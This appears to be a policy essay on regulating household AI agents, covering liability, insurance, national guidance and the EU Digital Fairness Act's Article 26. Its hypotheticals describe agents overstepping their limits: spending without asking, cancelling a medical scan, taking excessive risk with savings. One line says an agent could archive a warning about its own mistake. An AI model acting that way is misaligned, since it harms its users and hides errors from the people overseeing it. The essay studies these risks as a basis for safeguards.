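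Other companies sell insurance specifically for AI. In April 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs much worse than it did at first. An agent that had always sent 0.5% of payments to the wrong account might never trigger a payout. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, combines insurance with an audit of the agent against its own safety standard, which gives providers a financial reason to fix weaknesses before anyone makes a claim.

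Insurers can usually cope with large losses that happen at different times, but an insurer that covered several providers using the same flawed model might have to pay all their claims at once.

### Can one company answer for the whole system?

Reed and colleagues argue that no company in the supply chain has both the knowledge and the control needed to take full responsibility. Developers may not know about weaknesses, or may keep them secret for commercial reasons. Other risks appear only when a model, a tool and a customer's system work together. The researchers would therefore keep the regulated business that uses the AI primarily responsible, but give the other companies duties that reflect their contribution, knowledge and control. Microsoft, which sells AI agents, funded the work.

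The provider of a personal agent chooses its model, tools and permissions, and decides when the agent must stop for approval. The provider can test these together and leave out any feature it cannot make safe. It also hears about failures from all its users, while each user sees only their own. Kolt proposes dividing liability according to who can prevent harm and who has the resources to put it right. He warns that if liability depended on control alone, companies could escape it by controlling their agents less.

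The provider can also spread the cost of losses among its users. If unrecovered losses average $93 per user per year, the provider could refund them all by charging each user about $8 a month. Many people would pay that to avoid a small chance of losing $5,000. Users would still need to bear a small part of each loss, or they would have little reason to give clear instructions. A small provider would also need insurance against a flaw that hit all its users at once, and insurers are wary of that risk.

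Reed and colleagues' argument is convincing for fines and other punishments, because it is unfair to blame a company for a weakness it could not have discovered, but it is less convincing for compensation. Manufacturers have long had to pay for injuries caused by a supplier's defective parts, and can then try to recover the money from the supplier. The same approach would suit lost savings, with the provider paying the user first and then arguing with the model's developer about whose mistake it was.

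## What would rules written for action contain?

Rules for agents would need to specify what an agent may do without asking, how a bank or shop can identify it, what records its provider keeps, how people can stop it and who pays when it goes wrong. Governments have begun to publish documents on most of these points. The EU's Digital Fairness Act, which has the most specific legal duties of these, was still a proposal in December 2026.

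### Guidance that names agents

Singapore's government published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises organisations that use agents to limit the tools and data an agent can reach before deploying it. They should judge an agent's risk partly by whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. By that test, an agent that can cancel a hospital appointment is riskier than one that can only look it up. Each agent should also have its own identity, linked to someone accountable for it, and a person should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions.

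Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, followed in February with guidance on how the GDPR applies to agents. The guidance is not binding, but the AEPD can fine organisations that break the GDPR itself. An organisation that uses an agent remains responsible for the personal data the agent handles. The AEPD pays particular attention to memory, because an agent may carry information from one task into another. For example, a household agent that has given a clinic its user's medical history should not still have access to that history when it shops for insurance.

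The AEPD also recommends a rule of thumb from computer security. Without human supervision, an agent should have no more than two of these three abilities: reading content from untrusted sources, accessing sensitive data, and taking actions with outside effects. An agent that pays invoices from an inbox has all three, since strangers can e-mail it, it has access to the bank details, and it can send money. Under this rule, somebody would have to supervise its payments, or it would have to stop reading e-mails from unknown senders.

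In March, the British regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications published a joint paper on agentic AI through their Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The paper looks at how existing laws apply and creates no new duties. The competition regulator's consumer law guidance from the same month is more specific, but it also explains existing law.

The United States has concentrated on technical standards. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for agents. That month its cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on a project about how organisations can tell agents apart, limit their access and trace an action back to the person who authorised it. Banks say they cannot do these things with outside agents. NIST's standards are voluntary, although companies often write them into contracts.

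Some binding rules apply to agents although they were not written for today's products. Most American states have had a law on contracts made by "electronic agents" for over 20 years, and California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy covers agents as well as other AI. China's E-Commerce Law of 2018 makes a contract concluded by an automated system binding on whoever uses the system. These laws help decide who is responsible after an agent acts, but they do not require anyone to limit what the agent can do.

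### What the Digital Fairness Act would require

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. It would also add rules on digital markets, including manipulative website design and subscriptions. Article 26 covers software that makes contracts for consumers.

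Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, gives the fullest account of that article. The proposal covers any "automated system", defined as software that can make decisions and take actions with legal effects for its user without human intervention. This includes systems that a person oversees. The definition does not depend on the AI Act's, so it may also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules, according to a law firm's analysis reported in Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*.

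Article 26 applies to any business that offers such a system to consumers, whether it is a shop with its own assistant or the provider of an agent that buys from many shops. When consumers first use the agent, they must expressly choose one of three settings:

1. They confirm every contract the agent proposes.
2. They confirm only some contracts, using criteria they set themselves, such as a maximum price.
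3. They confirm nothing, and the agent makes contracts alone.

Consumers can change the setting at any time. According to Dolejš, the provider must also confirm the choice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an e-mail. Before asking for confirmation, the agent must show the main facts about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity. The recitals, which explain the articles, add that consumers keep their rights even if they let the agent act alone. Someone whose agent ordered ten dishwashers could therefore still withdraw from the purchase within 14 days.

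Whatever the consumer's setting, Article 26(4)(b) requires the agent to disclose any payment the provider gets for proposing a contract, or any other conflict of interest involving the seller, and to wait for confirmation. An agent about to buy the €500 dishwasher from the shop that pays its provider a commission would have to tell the consumer about the commission and ask before buying. Existing consumer law does not clearly require this.

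This requirement is weaker than a duty of loyalty, although Legal 500 describes it as one "written as a product specification". A loyal agent would have bought the same dishwasher elsewhere for €480, whereas this agent only has to reveal the commission and ask for approval. A user who does not know about the cheaper offer may well agree.

The duty could also produce many requests. If a user chooses the third setting and makes 60 purchases a year, 45 of them from shops that pay the provider, the agent would still have to ask 45 times, or almost once a week. An agent funded by subscriptions could buy without interruption. That gives providers a reason to avoid commissions, but people who can afford a subscription would get the more independent agent.

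Conflicts of interest are harder to define for a shop's own assistant, because a shop always has an interest in selling its own goods. If that counts as a conflict, the assistant could never buy anything without asking the customer. If it does not, a large retailer's assistant could recommend the retailer's most profitable products and buy them without asking. Parliament and the Council, which must agree on the final text, could settle this by defining a conflict more precisely.

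### Enforcement and limits of the proposal

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that a breach of any of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice. The European Commission could investigate some widespread infringements itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The present directive entitles consumers harmed by an unfair practice to remedies, including compensation, and the proposal keeps the substance of that directive.

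Compensation matters because the EU's product liability rules do not cover purely financial loss. If a user requires confirmation above €200 and the agent spends €700 without asking, the user could argue that the provider broke Article 26 and owes them the difference. The provider might reply that it offered the setting and that the agent's failure to follow it was an isolated fault. The user's claim would be stronger if the final text required the setting to work as well as to be available.

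Article 26 would not affect much of the household agent's work. It excludes financial services, so it would not cover an agent that moves savings into an investment scheme. It probably would not cover the €1,200 for the roofer either, because the user had already hired the roofer and the agent was paying a debt, not making a contract. Cancelling a hospital scan does not create a contract either. Even a user who had chosen to confirm every contract could therefore lose the money and the scan without being asked about either.

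Consumers also have to choose well. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), written by a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises the proposal for leaving too much responsibility for online manipulation with users. The criticism is of the whole proposal, but it fits Article 26. In Yan's experiment, even people who had set their own permission rules approved most of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

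Article 10 of the proposal could also help, because it would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A provider that made the "confirm nothing" setting look like the only sensible choice might break this rule, since the banned designs include making consumers think they have no alternative to a highlighted option. The ban would protect consumers when they choose a setting, but not when they are tired and approving their tenth request of the day.

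The table compares what the main documents ask for. None of them is binding in itself, although the GDPR stands behind the Spanish guidance.

| | Singapore's framework | Spanish guidance | NIST's work | Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Explains the binding GDPR | Voluntary, in development | Proposal, binding if adopted |
| Limits on authority | Limited tools, data and autonomy | Access only to the personal data a task needs | Ways to grant narrow permissions | The user chooses which contracts to confirm |
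| Identity of the agent | Each agent linked to someone responsible | Not a main subject | The central subject | Not a main subject |
| Records of actions | Logging and monitoring | Enough to trace what happened to personal data | Records that link actions to a person | Confirmation of the user's chosen setting |
| Stopping and undoing | Approval before irreversible actions, and a way to shut the agent down | Human oversight and reversible actions where possible | Not a main subject | The user can change the setting, and rights to withdraw remain |
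| Conflicts of interest | Not a main subject | Not a main subject | Not a main subject | Disclosure and confirmation |
| Who pays | No new rule | Existing GDPR right to compensation | No rule | Provider, if it commits an unfair practice |

The last row is the weakest because none of these documents specifies who bears the loss when a provider follows every rule and its agent still pays the wrong person.

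### Supervising an agent while it works

Most of these measures apply when a company sets up an agent or a consumer first opens it. Two groups of scholars argue that regulators need to keep monitoring agents after that.

Regulators usually expect a firm to identify risks, add safeguards, monitor for failures and correct them. Reed and colleagues find that agents disrupt this sequence from the start, because a firm cannot plan for actions nobody foresaw. An agent may pass work to an untrustworthy agent. It may also tolerate more risk than its user would, which is hard to detect before something goes wrong. For example, a saver who asks for "the best rate" may never learn that the agent is risking everything for two extra percentage points.

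Reed and colleagues conclude that supervision after the event no longer works for managing risk. They want regulators to supervise actively and to extend their powers to the rest of the supply chain. A financial regulator, for example, might order a model's developer to warn every bank and provider about a newly found weakness, and order providers to switch off payments until they had fixed it. At present, it usually has power only over the bank.

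Gardhouse and colleagues reach a similar position by examining the EU's AI Act. The Act assumes that regulators can define what a system includes when it goes on sale, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clearly separate role. These assumptions don't hold well for an agent that gains new tools and memories every week. The researchers argue that rules built around a fixed product will miss risks that arise in use, and that making providers disclose more will not solve the problem of responsibility being spread across many companies. Regulators who check only periodically also lack the means to step in while an agent is acting.

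Some certification may be worth keeping. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for what Reed and colleagues describe as effectively a driving test for self-driving vehicles. They consider such schemes too specific to offer general lessons, since a general-purpose agent has no single activity to test. But a regulator could test activities separately, for example by checking that an agent refuses a forged invoice before allowing it to handle payments. The regulator would have to repeat the test whenever the provider replaced the model.

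Continuous monitoring would work best against errors that many agents share. If an update made thousands of agents misread electricity bills, a regulator with live figures could have the payments stopped within hours. Monitoring would do little for a single household whose agent copied the wrong account number. It could also be intrusive, because a full record of what household agents do would include people's medical appointments and bank balances. Regulators could avoid most of that intrusion by collecting only totals, such as how many payments users disputed after each update. Even this would need technical staff, and the EU's AI Office was already short of them.

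### The case against new rules

Many lawyers and companies think existing law is flexible enough. The European Commission's review of consumer law found that the three main directives were still relevant and that their reliance on broad principles had given businesses the certainty they needed. Apple, Google and TikTok argued in submissions that current EU law already addresses the harms the new Digital Fairness Act is meant to tackle, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, from the Brussels think tank EPC. The technology industry association CCIA made a similar case in October, and argues in *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns* (Peters, 2026) that the Commission should strengthen enforcement of existing rules.

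Courts and tribunals have applied existing law to new software without much trouble, as in the Air Canada chatbot case. But the Commission's review also found gaps, and it covered 2017 to 2023, before the public could use agents to shop. Its conclusion that broad principles work is therefore weak evidence that they work for agents.

Christoph Busch, a law professor in Osnabrück, says the proposal covers subjects that the Digital Services Act and the AI Act leave out, including AI buying agents. His comments appear in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of experts' reactions. Busch is not a neutral judge of Article 26, since Dolejš reports that the Commission's impact assessment draws on his work on agents, but he seems to be right about the dishwasher commission. A court could read the general ban on misleading practices as requiring an agent to disclose a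 commission before it buys, but a shopper would first have to notice the €20 commission and decide it was worth suing over.

Before the proposal came out, CERRE, a regulation think tank, sensibly suggested that the new Act should fill clearly identified gaps instead of adding another layer of rules. The rule on commissions meets that test, but a second general duty not to mislead consumers would not, because the law already has one.

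Another objection is that early rules can preserve the products on sale when lawmakers write them. Article 26's three settings closely resemble the approval screens of 2026. In a few years, a better agent might learn which purchases its user cares about, or a bank might check payments so well that asking the user added nothing. The provider would still have to offer the three settings. EU cookie rules, for example, require websites to get consent before storing most tracking files on a visitor's device, and the result has been years of banners that many people dismiss without reading.

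In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the proposal respects technological neutrality, the principle that law should not favour one technical design, and whether it protects consumers well enough when they use agents. Broader drafting would help with neutrality. The American statute on electronic agents has lasted since 1999 because it describes what a program does rather than what its screen looks like. The EU could similarly require providers to let users set limits that their agent cannot exceed, and let providers decide how to build this in.

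New duties may also favour large companies. Suppose it costs a provider €500,000 a year to build the settings, keep the records and check for conflicts. A provider with 10 million users would pay 5 cents per user, while one with 20,000 users would pay €25. The proposal applies to businesses of every size and, according to Dolejš, size matters only when authorities set a penalty. Providers would also have little time to prepare, since the rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force.

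The largest companies nevertheless oppose the Act. Their opposition does not prove that the duties would hurt them more than small providers, because most of the Act concerns advertising, addictive design and games, which matter far more to their income than the duties do. A standard that everyone could use for free would help small providers more than an exemption would. An exemption would also leave their users unprotected, and a small company's agent can empty an account just as quickly as a large company's.

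### Rules that expire

Lawmakers could also add a sunset clause, so that Article 26 would lapse after, for example, five years unless Parliament and the Council renewed it. To decide on renewal, they would have to look at evidence that does not exist yet, such as how many people use the third setting and how often they regret it. If the three settings had become pointless, they would lapse without a majority having to vote to abolish them.

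A useful rule with an expiry date may disappear if politicians cannot agree on its replacement. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary law that let messaging services keep scanning for child abuse material. It was due to expire in August 2024, and lawmakers had to extend it because they had not finished the permanent one. Providers may also put off expensive changes if they expect a rule to lapse.

End dates are probably best kept for details that depend on current products, such as the number of settings. The duty to disclose a commission should be permanent, because agents will have conflicts of interest however well they work. A right to compensation should be permanent too, since a user who lost money in the sixth year would otherwise have a weaker claim than one who lost it in the fifth.

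### The household agent under the strongest package

Suppose a country adopted the most protective parts of these instruments and proposals and applied them to financial services and healthcare as well as shopping. The agent would carry proof of its identity and of its user's permission. The bank would enforce spending limits and a list of approved account numbers. Clinics and banks would briefly delay actions that are hard to reverse. The agent would have to ask the user before delaying medical care, ending insurance or accepting a deal that earned its provider a commission. Its provider would keep records, report errors to a regulator and refund wrong payments before recovering the money from other companies.

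| What goes wrong | What the package would do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| €1,200 goes to a stranger instead of the roofer | The bank refuses an account that is not on the list | The roofer waits until the user adds the right account |
| The agent cancels a scan | The clinic holds the slot for an hour and texts the patient | A patient who misses the text loses the slot |
| The agent picks a €500 dishwasher for the commission | The agent discloses the commission and asks | The user may not know that another shop charges €480 |
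| Savings go to an unlicensed scheme | The bank blocks the transfer, or the provider refunds it | An uninsured provider may be unable to pay |
| The home insurance lapses | The agent has to ask before letting it end | The agent may overlook the insurer's e-mail and never ask |
| The agent removes a stranger from a waiting list | Records show which agent did it | The stranger has already lost the place |

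This would work only if the clinic sends its text to the patient's phone and the bank enforces the limits. If the text went to the inbox the agent manages, the agent could archive the warning about its own mistake. If the agent hands a payment to another agent, a cap in the user's instructions may get lost, but the bank will apply its own cap to whichever agent sends the order.

The package works best for payments, because someone can block money before it moves or replace it afterwards. It does much less for a user whose agent declined a job interview. A refund can't bring back the vacancy. A rule that made the agent ask before turning down work would help only if the agent recognised the message as an invitation. Holding a hospital slot also disadvantages other patients, one of whom could have had that hour's notice.

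Users would still approve some bad actions. They would also pay slightly too much when their agent bargained poorly, because a poor price does not break any limit. A shopper could still buy €90 shoes from a convincing fake shop if they approved the shop's account. The provider would probably argue that this approval released it from the duty to refund, and lawmakers would have to decide whether it did.

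People who run open-source agents on their own computers would be the least protected. Their bank could enforce the same limits and their clinic could send the same text, but there might be no provider to disclose a conflict, report an error or pay a refund. Requiring every agent to have a provider would solve this, but it would ban software that some people choose because no company controls it. A bank could instead let such agents pay only approved accounts, cap the payments at a small amount, and have the user bear any loss below the cap.
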